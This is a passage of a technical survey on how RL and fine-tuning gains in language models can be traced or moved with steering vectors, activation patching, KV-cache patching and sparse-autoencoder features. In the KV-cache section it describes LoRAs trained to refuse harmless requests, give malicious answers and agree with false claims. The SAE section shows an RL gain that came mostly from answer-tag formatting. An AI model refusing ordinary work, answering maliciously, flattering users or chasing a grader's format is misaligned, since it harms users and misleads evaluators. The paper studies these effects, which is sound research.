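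A larger change in behavior could still explain it. The distilled 32B model's first choice differed from the base model's on 23% of tokens, about twice the figure for ORZ-32B. In the comparison described earlier, supervised fine-tuning also moved the weights of Qwen2.5-32B more than twice as far as reinforcement learning did. *Sparse but Critical* compared the DAPO model with a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 42,000 examples of R1-style reasoning. The fine-tuned model's probabilities differed from the base model's at more positions, spread throughout the answer, and it more often promoted words outside the base model's top three. That last result is partly a difference in kind, so the two explanations overlap.

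The number of differing tokens doesn't predict recovery well across all the pairs. On MATH-500, the hybrids for the two smallest distilled models steered about as many tokens as the one for ORZ-32B but recovered almost nothing. Among the distilled models, the one with the most steered tokens recovered the most. This counts against a simple explanation based on size, although the base models again differ. The researchers suggest that larger base models can already take more of the steps that distillation teaches.

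The method may also have worked badly on some distilled models. For R1-Distill-14B, two categories, "Problem Restatement" and "Metacognitive Markers", accounted for 99% of the steered positions on MATH-500, so the hybrid effectively had two vectors. For ORZ-32B, the three most common categories accounted for only 58%. The researchers acknowledge that better-fitted vectors might recover more from distilled models. In image-generation experiments by Meral and colleagues, fitted vectors succeeded where averaged ones had failed, which makes this more plausible.

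Constant vectors came close to matching supervised training in the experiments by Adila and colleagues, so supervised training is not in itself the obstacle. The text the model learns to imitate may matter more. In an earlier study, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found that R1-Distill models wrote 27.6 sentences per answer, compared with 14.4 for ordinary models, and more often expressed uncertainty or abandoned an approach. Mean-difference vectors could increase or reduce these behaviors, but the team found and applied them in the distilled models. That doesn't show that the vectors would work in a base model, and *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* describes a direction for backtracking that works only after the training.

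The evidence so far shows that a few gated vectors reproduce these RL gains much better than these distillation gains, but it doesn't show why. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on answers written by ORZ-32B would help to settle this, because the training would be supervised but the text would stay close to what the base model already writes. If a hybrid then recovered about 60% on MATH-500, the source of the text would explain the result better than the training method. Another test would scale down the weight change of R1-Distill-32B until the model differed from the base model on only 12% of tokens. Results from QwQ-32B can't distinguish between the explanations, because its supervised stage could have produced both a large change and new kinds of steps.

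### Timing without the trained model

As built, the hybrid needs to run the trained model for every token. To do without the trained model, researchers would need to predict the right moments from the base model alone. A list of trigger words would not work, because "the" was among the most common words at positions where the DAPO model's probabilities differed strongly from the base model's, yet the probabilities barely differed at most occurrences of "the".

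The base model's uncertainty is a more promising signal. The SimpleRL model differed from the base model mainly where the base model's probabilities were spread over several tokens, so a gate that responded to uncertainty might find many of the right positions. But the DAPO model, which gained more, also changed tokens that the base model had predicted with confidence, and such a gate would miss those.

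Part of the gain may also not require a gate. The hybrid based on Qwen2.5-7B and ORZ-7B scored 75.7% on MATH-500, while the constant vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained for the same base model scored 74.7% with no gate and no trained model at run time. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the unsteered model scored 63.9% in one test and 45.9% in the other, and the constant vectors acted on every layer. Still, the base model's own layers vary the effect of a constant vector, and this may provide some of what the hybrid gets from the trained model.

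Researchers can also train a separate component to make the decisions. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, did this with small models that they trained from scratch to predict the movements of agents. The agents visited colored locations in a set order, either on a grid or as a simulated four-legged robot. With the model frozen, the team fitted one controller for each subgoal, such as reaching a particular color. A controller changes the residual stream e in a middle layer to

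e + Ue

where U is a low-rank matrix. The shift depends on e, so a controller is closer to a LoRA than to a steering vector. When the team switched the controllers on in the right order, the frozen model completed longer routes, in new combinations, with a high success rate. It could already reach each location, and only the sequence was missing.

The team then trained a network to find the controllers and the switching times without labels. The network keeps a code z that specifies the current controller, and at each step it proposes a new code z̃. A gate β between 0 and 1 mixes the two:

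z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_{t−1}

The current controller stays on when β is near 0, and the new one replaces it when β is near 1. After training on recorded movements, without rewards, the network opened its gate almost exactly when the agent changed destination.

The team used reinforcement learning only at this stage, to train a policy that reads the frozen model's activations and chooses the codes. The reward came only after a complete route, which the base model completed about once in a million attempts. An adapted version of GRPO, applied to the base model in the usual way, failed to learn within a million episodes, while reinforcement learning on the codes reached a high success rate. Learning on the codes failed, however, when the network had to switch controllers at every step.

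This design keeps the gain out of the base model's weights and doesn't need an RL-tuned copy of the base model running alongside it. But the policy and the controller network have learned weights, so the gain is in these new components rather than in fixed activations. The timing of the switches also came from imitating recorded behavior, and reinforcement learning determined only which controller to use next. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest reasoning in language models as a next step but don't test it.

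## Copying activations input by input

Per-input patching runs the trained model on each prompt and copies its activations into the base model, whereas fixed and gated vectors are the same for every prompt. Because the trained model has to keep running, the method is useful only for testing which activations carry a gain and whether the base model's own layers can use them.

### Patching in two directions

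In cross-model patching, researchers run a source model and a target model on the same text and copy activations from the source into the target, which generates the answer. They can replace the target's whole residual stream or a small part of it, at any layers and token positions, and the target computes the rest as usual.

If copying activations from the trained model to the base model improves the base model, those activations are sufficient to produce some of the gain. Copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary. If the trained model gets worse, its performance depended on what training had changed in those activations.

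Copying activations into the base model and removing them from the trained model can give different results. Suppose training gives a model two separate ways to notice an arithmetic mistake, either of which is enough. Copying one into the base model produces the gain, but removing one from the trained model changes nothing. If the gain requires both, removing either one eliminates it, and copying only one has no effect. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers often describe a successful patch as having found the mechanism, when they have only found one set of activations that is sufficient. It recommends running both tests.

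The necessity test can also reveal more of a chain of computation than the sufficiency test. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a small circuit recognizes the words "Nobel Peace" using an attention head and then a neuron. The sufficiency test identifies only the neuron, because its output already includes the head's contribution and restoring it is enough to restore the behavior. The necessity test identifies the words, the head and the neuron, because disrupting any of them breaks the behavior.

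### The first use of the method

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model patching to explain why supervised fine-tuning on arithmetic had made Llama-7B better at keeping track of objects in boxes. Each prompt listed the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F" and so on) and ended with "Box F contains the". Llama-7B named the right object 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, one with a LoRA and one without, each did so 82% of the time.

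The team identified 72 attention heads that do this task in Llama-7B. With all other heads disabled, accuracy stayed at 66%. Some of these heads find the position of the right box in the list, others carry that position to the end of the prompt, and a final group uses it to retrieve the object. In the fine-tuned models, the same 72 heads reached 72% to 73% on their own, so training had mostly strengthened an existing circuit. It had also expanded the circuit to 175 heads.

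The team then copied the output of each group of heads from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B. Copying the final group's output raised Llama-7B's performance to that of the fine-tuned models. Copying the output of the heads that carry the position gave a smaller but still substantial improvement.

The smaller improvement, from copying the position-carrying heads' output, is more informative. The final group's output contains the identity of the object, so copying it may do little more than give Llama-7B the answer. The position-carrying heads supply only a place in the list, and Llama-7B's own heads still have to retrieve the object at that place. The improvement suggests that the base model could use the fine-tuned models' activations.

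*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds that a direction for truthfulness transfers well between base and post-trained models, but a direction for refusing requests transfers only to a limited extent.

### A gain from the model's other mode

The most direct patching experiment on reinforcement learning is *The Thinking Leakage* (October 2026). Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in its direct mode with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. Accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, and the average answer grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200. Words and phrases that signal second thoughts, such as "wait", rose from 1.3 per answer to 13.

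The base model in this experiment had already been through extensive post-training and could reason at length. In thinking mode, it scored 74% on the same problems. Direct mode uses the same weights, but the prompt ends with an empty reasoning section (an opening marker followed immediately by a closing marker). The team suspected that reinforcement learning had mostly brought thinking-mode behavior into direct mode, an effect they call thinking leakage.

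To test this, the team looked for the part of the activations that differs between the modes. The base model generated direct answers to 128 training problems, then processed each answer twice, once after each kind of prompt. At every layer, the team took the average difference in activations between the two passes as one direction and added seven more that captured most of the remaining variation. These eight directions span what the team calls the think subspace. The team did not use the RL-tuned model to choose them.

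The patch replaces only the part of the target's activations that lies in this subspace:

h_target ← h_target + QQᵀ(h_source − h_target)

The matrix Q has eight columns, one for each direction. Multiplying the difference between the source and target activations by Qᵀ gives eight numbers, one for the difference along each direction, and multiplying these by Q turns them back into a full-length vector. For example, with activations of two numbers and a single direction, let Q = (1, 0)ᵀ, the target be (3, 5) and the source be (7, 1). The patched target is (7, 5), with the first number from the source and the second unchanged.

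The team patched the outputs of the first 35 of the model's 36 layers at every token, so the source supplied 280 numbers per token, eight for each layer. As controls, they patched the eight directions in which the base model's activations vary most, found by principal component analysis (PCA), and eight random directions.

Each version answered each of the 90 problems twice, for 180 answers per version. The team sampled the two unpatched models again for this experiment, so their scores differ slightly from those above.

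| Model that writes the answer | Patched subspace | Correct answers out of 180 | Accuracy | Share of the RL gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 34 | 18.9% | |
| Base | Think | 54 | 30.0% | 50% recovered |
| Base | PCA | 44 | 24.4% | 25% recovered |
| Base | Random | 38 | 21.1% | 10% recovered |
| RL-tuned | None | 74 | 41.1% | |
| RL-tuned | Think | 44 | 24.4% | 75% removed |
| RL-tuned | PCA | 65 | 36.1% | 22% removed |
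| RL-tuned | Random | 75 | 41.7% | −3% removed |

The RL gain is 40 correct answers, and patching the think subspace into the base model recovered 20 of them. If the 180 answers were independent, the difference between two rows could easily be off by 16 answers in either direction, and the 95% interval for the recovered share would run from about 14% to 86%. This calculation is rough because the answers come in pairs on the same problems.

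Patching the think subspace into the base model therefore very probably recovered some of the gain from RL. But it produced only 10 more correct answers than the PCA control, a difference that chance could explain, and the random control's 4 extra answers are well within the noise. The evidence from patching in the other direction is stronger. The RL-tuned model lost 30 correct answers when the think subspace was patched, compared with 9 for the PCA subspace, and the team had chosen this as their main comparison before seeing any AIME results. The experiment shows fairly clearly that the RL-tuned model depends on these eight directions, but less clearly that these directions in particular are what the base model lacks.

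The size of the subspace matters too. Patching only the average difference between the modes, which is a single direction, removed 22% of the gain instead of 75%. Expanding the subspace to 16 directions raised the share of the gain recovered from 50% to 60%, a difference of only 4 answers.

### Evidence from weights, steering and attention heads

The team also tested the leakage hypothesis by exaggerating the weight change. They multiplied it by a factor c, with no further training, so that the weights became

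W₀ + cΔW

where W₀ is the base model's weights. If reinforcement learning had moved the model towards its thinking mode, a larger c should move it further. At c = 3, accuracy in direct mode reached 72%, just below the thinking mode's 74%, and no value of c exceeded that. Half of the answers at c = 3 also contained the marker that closes a reasoning section. The prompt had already closed that section, and the base model had never written the marker in 1,260 direct answers. Across all the scaled models, it typically appeared about nine-tenths of the way through the answer, as it does in thinking mode.

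Raising the factor further, to c = 5, reduced accuracy to 42%, and two-thirds of the answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. The team tried these factors on the same 90 problems, so the 72% is probably a little too high.

A steering experiment in the paper's appendix is even more relevant to portability. The team averaged the base model's activations in each mode, subtracted one average from the other and added the resulting vector to the base model at layer 18. Accuracy in direct mode rose from 19% to 47% at three-quarters strength and to 60% at full strength, although a quarter of the answers at full strength hit the token limit. Both scores are higher than the RL-tuned model's, so a fixed vector derived without reinforcement learning can match that model's accuracy here, though with longer answers (9,200 tokens on average at three-quarters strength).

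The vector may not reproduce everything that reinforcement learning did. At half strength, it made the base model write "wait" and similar words about as often as the RL-tuned model did, but accuracy was only 29%. That gap is only suggestive because the test used one answer per problem.

Attention to the empty reasoning section seems to keep the base model in direct mode. When the team blocked attention to that section in the 5% of heads that attend to it most, the activations moved 78% of the way towards thinking mode. Blocking the same number of random heads moved them 3%. Reinforcement learning appears to work through some of the same heads. Copying the output of one of them from the RL-tuned model into the base model produced 44% of the total shift towards thinking mode. These tests measured activations on fixed text, not accuracy. The effects of separate heads also can't simply be added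 together, since they sum to 250% over all the heads the team patched.

The reward depended only on the final answer, so it is not obvious why training would favor thinking-mode behavior. Zhu and colleagues found that correct answers resembled thinking-mode text slightly more than wrong answers to the same problem did. A single GRPO step on these answers moved the activations towards thinking mode. When the team shuffled the advantages within each group of answers, the step moved the activations slightly away from thinking mode.

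These results come from a model that already had a thinking mode. A base model fresh from pre-training has no thinking mode for behavior to leak from, so the same patch might recover less of its gain from reinforcement learning.

### When a patch carries the answer

In the thinking-leakage experiment, the source model processed the whole text and supplied 280 new numbers for every token. Some of those numbers could contain information about the particular problem as well as the way of solving it, and this risk increases with the amount a patch copies.

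A single full activation vector can hold a great deal about a solution. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve school mathematics problems step by step, then asked it for immediate answers. It got 84.6% right with written steps and 8.7% without. They then copied the residual stream at one layer from one token of the written solution into the last token of the direct prompt, and let the model continue. For 99.5% of problems, at least one such copy led to the right answer.

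That figure overstates the effect because the team tried a very large number of copies for each problem, and a typical copy succeeded only 20% to 30% of the time. But when they replaced the successful vectors with random ones of the same length, only 20.7% still worked, so the copied vectors must have contained information about the solution.

This makes successful full-state patches in late layers hard to interpret. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes models trained, without reinforcement learning, to keep to the correct answer when a prompt suggests a wrong one. Copying one activation vector from such a model into the base model at layer 26 recovered 78% of the gain on prompts where only the trained model had been right. Patches in early layers recovered little of it. The late vector may carry a general tendency to ignore suggestions, or just the right answer.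 *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) points out that replacing the whole residual stream can transfer several properties at once.

One way to tell these apart is to change the content and keep the skill. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) does this when patching between prompts that follow abstract patterns such as ABA. The source and target prompts share a pattern but no tokens, so the source activations can supply the rule but not the answer. A similar control for reinforcement learning would copy the think subspace from the RL-tuned model's work on a different problem. If the base model still improved, the patch would be carrying the skill.

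Patching a small subspace reduces the risk of copying the answer but introduces another problem, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls an interpretability illusion. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first varies with the input, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed. If the source is (2, 0) and the target is (0, 0), copying both numbers has no effect on the output. Copying only the component along the diagonal, however, changes the target to (1, 1), and the output changes because the second number is no longer 0.

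This can happen in real models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which patching one direction in an MLP reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP did not reduce it. The think subspace is less prone to this problem than most because the team derived it from real differences between the two modes rather than by searching for directions with large effects. The reverse patch also harmed the RL-tuned model far more than the controls did, which would be surprising if that model did not use these directions.

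Copying tokens can recover most of a gain without copying any activations, as *Sparse but Critical* showed. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, with Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems. They used the RL-tuned model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the RL-tuned model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain.

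The team also kept that opening but used the base model's first choice at the later positions where the models differed. Accuracy was only 14.7%, so most of the later benefit came from the RL-tuned model's particular choices. The models and problems differ from those in the thinking-leakage experiment, but copying a few tokens evidently can recover more than copying eight directions at nearly every layer. Activation patching is worth doing only because researchers can compare one set of activations with another.

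### Copying only the KV cache

The thinking-leakage patch acted on every token, so it could not separate how a model processes the prompt from how it generates the answer. A researcher can separate the two by copying only the KV cache, so that the trained model processes the prompt and the base model generates the answer.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, did this with supervised LoRAs, so none of their results involves reinforcement learning. They trained a separate LoRA for each of 12 tasks on each of three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, all of which had already had instruction tuning. The tasks fall into three classes:

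- **Conventions:** always answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and showing the working when the prompt asks for only a number.
- **Dispositions:** giving harmful or malicious answers on many subjects after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and agreeing with false claims.
- **Capabilities:** converting shipping records into a fixed data format, translating sentences into a formal structure of intents and labels, and writing the pronunciation of Georgian and Hungarian words.

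The researchers copied the fine-tuned model's cache into the base model at three levels of coverage. The lowest level covered every prompt token except the last, and the middle level covered the whole prompt. The highest level also covered the answer, which required the fine-tuned model to process each answer token after the base model had written it. At every level, the base model's weights chose the answer tokens.

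Conventions mostly moved with the cache. The weakest was writing without capitals, which reached only about 48% on Qwen2.5-7B. Dispositions also moved substantially, provided the cache included the last token of the prompt. After training on bad medical advice, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. With the fine-tuned model's full cache, the base model did so 4.8% of the time, compared with 0% on its own. Capabilities generally did not move, apart from some of the pronunciation skill.

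In the other direction, a fine-tuned model that read the base model's cache mostly lost its conventions and dispositions but kept its capabilities. At the highest level of coverage, however, it lost its capability on the two tasks with structured output. Some of that loss came from broken output, since 17% to 41% of the answers on the sentence-structure task collapsed into repetition.

Loos and Eberle combine the two tests in a four-way table:

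| | The fine-tuned model relies on its own cache | The fine-tuned model works without its own cache |
|---|---|---|
| **Its cache is enough for the base model** | German, no capitals, refusal, misalignment, agreeing with false claims, showing the working (Qwen models) | Showing the working (Llama) |
| **Its cache is not enough** | Misalignment when the cache leaves out the last prompt token (Qwen models) | Data format, sentence structure, pronunciation |

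Most behaviors are in the top left or the bottom right. Those in the top left come mostly from the change in how the model processes the prompt, while those in the bottom right require the trained weights as the model generates its response.

A few tokens account for most of what the cache transfers. When Loos and Eberle extended the copied cache one token at a time, the base model's probabilities jumped at certain tokens of the system prompt and chat template, while the user's words added little. The prompt and template tokens are the same in every training example, and they suggest that fine-tuning learns to write a kind of steering signal into them. In Qwen3.5-4B, nearly all of the shift for conventions and dispositions came from the end of the template, which includes an empty reasoning section like the one in the thinking-leakage experiment. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning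 may therefore both use these fixed tokens, though the overlap in positions doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same.

Whether a fine-tuned model relies on its cache also depends on how it was trained. On Qwen2.5-7B, the cache from a model fine-tuned to answer in German made the base model answer in German 78% to 97% of the time at every LoRA learning rate in the main comparison. But the fine-tuned model relied less on its own cache as the learning rate rose. At the standard rate of 0.00001, it stopped answering in German when it read the base model's cache, while at 20 times that rate, it still answered in German 86% of the time. Full fine-tuning behaved like a LoRA trained at about eight times the learning rate, and at its highest rate, the cache produced German in only 21% of the base model's answers. The capabilities were less sensitive to the learning rate. Even at ten times the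 standard rate, the cache never produced a correct data record or sentence structure in the base model.

The study leaves open whether an RL gain in mathematical accuracy would behave like a convention and move with the cache, or like a capability and not move. The capabilities it tested relied on a data format and 194 labels for sentence structure that appeared only in the training data, so the base model had no way to know them. The task closest to mathematical reasoning was showing the working. This did move with the cache on Qwen models, but an answer counted as a success if it contained at least two numbers, right or wrong.

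The results also cover only what ordinary fine-tuning writes into a cache, so they don't establish what a cache can hold. Loos and Eberle cite other work in which researchers matched fine-tuning on reasoning tasks by training cache entries directly.

### Where a signal appears and where training wrote it

Even a clean activation-patching result does not identify the weights responsible for a gain. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two interventions on Llama base models. One replaced the activations of a single attention head or neuron with those from the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The other replaced the weights of that head or neuron with the tuned ones and left the base model to compute the activations. The paper measured how far each intervention moved the base model's internal state in the direction associated with following a particular instruction,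 such as writing entirely in capital letters.

Activation patching pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, and weight patching to neurons in the early layers. Disabling the middle heads in the instruction-tuned model badly damaged its performance, but restoring them alone in the base model recovered little. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. The team concludes that the early neurons produce the signal and the middle heads gather it and pass it on. The team also traced the inputs of the 20 most important heads back to neurons, and on average weight patching had also found about 35% of those neurons.

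The difference arises because an activation patch overwrites everything that earlier layers have contributed. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) avoid this by switching a model between its base and fine-tuned weights from one token to the next. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach models invented facts about films, such as which actors appeared together. The models recovered nearly all of the new knowledge when the fine-tuned weights were used only on the first actor's name and the last token before the answer, and almost none when they were used everywhere except those two places. In some cases, using the fine-tuned weights on the last token alone was enough, even though the base weights had processed everything before it. A copied prompt cache would lack knowledge that a model retrieves this late, which fits the failure of the capabilities in the cache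 experiments.

The thinking-leakage experiment shows a similar separation for reinforcement learning. More than 99% of the activation shift towards thinking mode came from the base model's weights acting on slightly changed inputs, and less than 1% came directly from the weight change. When Zhu and colleagues deleted the part of the weight change that writes into the think subspace, accuracy barely changed (43.5% compared with 43.1%). They note that any small weight change in a deep network might show this pattern, so it is not evidence of leakage. It does mean that half of the gain could be moved through eight directions to which the weight change wrote almost nothing directly.

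## Representations that matter but cannot be transplanted

In the thinking-leakage experiment, patching the same eight directions helped the base model and hurt the RL-tuned model. In other experiments, removing a representation lowers the trained model's accuracy, but inserting it into the base model produces little or no improvement. Such a representation is necessary for the gain but not sufficient to produce it in the base model.

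A representation can be necessary in the trained model but have no effect when inserted into the base model if training also changes how later layers respond to it. Suppose an early layer produces a signal of strength r when it detects a possible mistake, and a later layer produces a correction of strength w × r, where w is how strongly it responds to the signal. In the base model, r and w are both 0, and training raises both to 1. Setting r to 0 in the trained model removes the correction, so the signal is necessary. Setting r to 1 in the base model produces no correction, because w is still 0.

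When researchers patch between two prompts in a single model, w is the same in both runs, but it may differ between two models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives other reasons a patch can fail, even within one model. For example, the copied activation may not fit its new context, or the behavior may depend on more of the activations than the patch covers. *How to use and interpret activation patching* explains that removal tests can also mislead, because other parts of a model sometimes take over when researchers disable a component. In one case they made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the component looked less important than it was.

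A failed transplant has three main explanations. Researchers may have copied the wrong part of the activations. The base model's later layers may not respond to what they copied. Or the state may have to last for many tokens, while the intervention supplies it only briefly.

### Features that make answers gradable

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked how reinforcement learning changed the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model that had already been through post-training. They trained it on mathematics problems with GRPO for 600 steps and saved a copy every 50 steps. Their method, Fixed-SAE Track, uses a single sparse autoencoder trained on activations from all 13 copies, including the base model. Each of its 12,288 features has the same direction in every copy, so the team could measure how much training strengthened or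 weakened that feature. Separate autoencoders would have listed their features in unrelated orders.

Training most strengthened the features that responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and the markers around formulas. It weakened features that responded to the people, objects and units in the problem, and to connecting text.

The reward helps to explain why formatting features grew. An answer earned it only if the number was correct and appeared inside answer tags or a box command. Du and colleagues therefore scored every answer in three ways:

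- **Strict accuracy** requires a correct number in the required wrapper, as the reward does.
- **Lenient accuracy** requires only a correct number.
- **Tag rate** is the share of answers with the wrapper, right or wrong.

Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy multiplied by the tag rate. A model can therefore greatly raise its strict score without solving more problems.

The team tested whether the strengthened features cause the gain by adding the features' directions to the base model's residual stream at layer 27. The table gives the results at the best of four strengths, with 95% intervals.

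| Model | Strict | Lenient | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0% (2.3–10.5) | 27.5% (20.3–36.1) | 9.2% (5.2–15.7) |
| Steered base | 19.2% (13.1–27.1) | 33.3% (25.5–42.2) | 60.0% (51.1–68.3) |
| RL-tuned | 17.5% (11.7–25.3) | 30.8% (23.3–39.6) | 53.3% (44.4–62.0) |

Under strict scoring, the steered model matched the RL-tuned one, mostly because it put its answers in the required tags more often. In one problem about DVDs, the base model reached the correct answer, 7, but got no credit because it left out the tags. The RL-tuned model did essentially the same arithmetic and included them.

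The intervals are wide because they come from only 120 answers per model. On strict scoring, the base model got 6 right, the RL-tuned model 21 and the steered model 23. On lenient scoring, the RL gain was just 4 answers, too few for a meaningful recovered share. The result also depends heavily on steering strength. Strict accuracy was 7.5% at half the best strength and zero at twice that strength.

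According to the paper's abstract, steering recovers "around 80%" of the performance gain. The paper doesn't show how this was calculated, and the strict scores in the table imply 114%. The uncertainty in the steered score alone gives a range of 65% to 177%, so 80% is possible. But a reader could easily think that steering transferred four-fifths of an improvement in mathematics, when it mostly transferred the use of answer tags.

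The choice of layer makes this result less surprising. The model has 28 layers, so at most one more layer processes a vector added at layer 27. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a vector in the last layer worked largely by promoting an opening word, and the formatting features may work similarly.

Prompting can produce some of the same gain. In a separate evaluation, Du and colleagues put a few worked examples in the base model's prompt. This raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost as high as the RL-tuned model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500, the examples raised accuracy only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the RL-tuned model reached 61.4%.

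Longer training improved accuracy as well as tag use. The shrinking learning rate had made progress seem to stop in the first run. When the team continued for another 2,000 steps at a constant rate, lenient accuracy reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model in the same test. Strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 40.8%, and the tag rate from 10.8% to 98.3%. At the base model's lenient accuracy, that tag rate would give a strict score of about 29.5%, so formatting accounts for about two-thirds of the strict gain. The steering experiment used the first run, so it does not test whether the extra accuracy can be moved to the base model.

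### Arithmetic features that resist injection

Du and colleagues also searched for features involved in the arithmetic itself, using four conditions: the features were strongly active in the base model's rare correct answers, they distinguished hard mathematics problems from trivial prompts, training strengthened them on several mathematics tests, and they were prominent late in the solution. They called this set R.

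Removing R from the RL-tuned model lowered lenient accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500, but barely changed scores on general knowledge and logic tests. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by no more than 0.8 percentage points, and removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. R is therefore necessary for some of the model's arithmetic. How much is unclear, because the loss on GSM8K was 11.6 points in this model but 34 to 37 points across models trained with four reinforcement learning algorithms.

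Adding R's directions to the base model did not reproduce the RL gain. The team then tried clamping, which sets the features to a chosen level instead of adding a fixed amount. At the best level, clamping raised accuracy by about 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning, so it recovered only 18% of the gain. The 34-point gain must come from a different evaluation than the 35.8% above, since a model that gained 34 points to reach that score would have started at about 2%. The sizes of the removal and injection effects therefore can't be compared directly.

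The team noticed that R stays active throughout the RL-tuned model's answers but fades during the base model's. They conclude that the arithmetic depends on a state the model has to sustain while it writes, which a static vector cannot supply. Their conclusion fits the observation, but the clamp is evidence against persistence as the whole explanation. If the clamp covered the whole answer, it kept the features active throughout, and most of the gain was still missing.

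Another possibility is that R mostly carries the results of calculations. By layer 27, the model has finished nearly all of its computation for the next token, and the activations must contain information about which digit to write, which changes at every step. Removing R would therefore damage the arithmetic, but holding it at one level would not supply the right digits. The errors after removal fit this explanation, because the RL-tuned model still wrote what looked like an orderly solution but with wrong numbers.

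Researchers could test this with per-input patching, which would copy the values of R that the RL-tuned model computes at each token into the base model, instead of clamping them to one level. If accuracy then rose by much more than 6 points, the clamp failed because it left out how the values change from token to token. At layer 27, however, the copied values might already contain the answer, so repeating the test with features from a middle layer would reveal more about the base model's abilities.

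The base model probably fails on these problems despite being able to do the arithmetic. Du and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that a related base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong under greedy decoding and its RL-tuned version got right. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, 23.5% of the answers were correct, and every problem had at least one correct answer.

### Sharper numbers that do not help

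*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a study of supervised fine-tuning, gives a clearer diagnosis. It tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with offsets of up to 95 months. To answer, the model treats June as 6, adds 4 and converts 10 to October. The base model got every question right when the sum was 12 or less, but only 36.3% right overall.

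Llama represents these numbers partly as positions on circles. On a circle with period T, the number v sits at the angle 2πv/T, which gives the coordinates

(cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T))

On a circle with a period of 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a point, so the circle encodes the last digit. Circles with other periods distinguish numbers that share a last digit. In the base model, the points are scattered around their ideal positions.

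The team trained two kinds of LoRA on questions with sums up to 24. The task LoRA was trained on the correct months in the ordinary way. The geometry LoRA's training did not use the correct months and only moved the model's average activations for the starting month and the offset towards their ideal positions on the circles. The task LoRA reached 71.9% and the geometry LoRA 73.3%, and both made the circles sharper.

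The team then tried to copy the sharper circles into the base model. At layer 18, they replaced the base model's coordinates in the planes for the starting month and the offset, 14 numbers in all, with those from a fine-tuned model. Accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%, no more than when they patched a random subspace of the same size.

They then patched the 16 directions in which the base and fine-tuned activations differed most. Accuracy rose to 65.5% with activations from the task LoRA and 68.9% with those from the geometry LoRA, recovering 82% and 88% of the gain from fine-tuning. The paper reports 91% to 94% because it divides the patched model's accuracy by the fine-tuned model's. By that measure, the unpatched base model would already score about 50%.

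To find out what these 16 directions carry, the team replaced their contents with averages over prompts that had one number in common.

| Contents of the 16 directions | Accuracy, task LoRA | Accuracy, geometry LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model's values for the same prompt | 65.5% | 68.9% |
| Average over prompts with the same sum | 62.9% | 60.5% |
| Average over prompts with the same offset | 38.5% | 22.2% |
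| Average over prompts with the same starting month | 31.8% | 20.7% |

The average for each sum worked almost as well as the original values, which suggests that the directions mainly carry the sum. They could instead carry the month, because prompts with the same sum also have the same answer. Copying values between prompts with sums of 10 and 22, which both give October, would help distinguish these explanations.

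In this experiment, the patch failed because it copied the wrong part of the activations. The later layers cannot have caused the failure, because each LoRA changed only one early layer (layer 3 or 4) and all the layers above it still had the base model's weights. The patch's effect also did not need to last through a long answer, since the model answers with a single month.

The sharper circles may still have contributed to the gain before layer 18. Layers between the LoRA and layer 18 can use clearer versions of the two numbers to compute a more accurate sum. By layer 18, the base model has probably already computed its own, less accurate sum, so correcting the two numbers there would come too late. Copying the circles at earlier layers would test this. Todd and colleagues did not remove the sharper circles from the fine-tuned models, so the experiment does not show that the gain depends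 on them. But the choice of planes did matter in training, since a LoRA trained to form the same shapes in random planes scored only 28.4%.

A second task gave a similar result. The model read text wrapped to a fixed width and had to put its own line breaks in the right places. The base model missed the target width by 13.5 characters on average, the task LoRA by 4.6 and the geometry LoRA by 7.3. The geometry LoRA's training shaped a three-dimensional spiral that tracks the number of characters since the last line break. Copying only this spiral into the base model at layer 5 reduced the average error from 13.5 to 12.9 characters.

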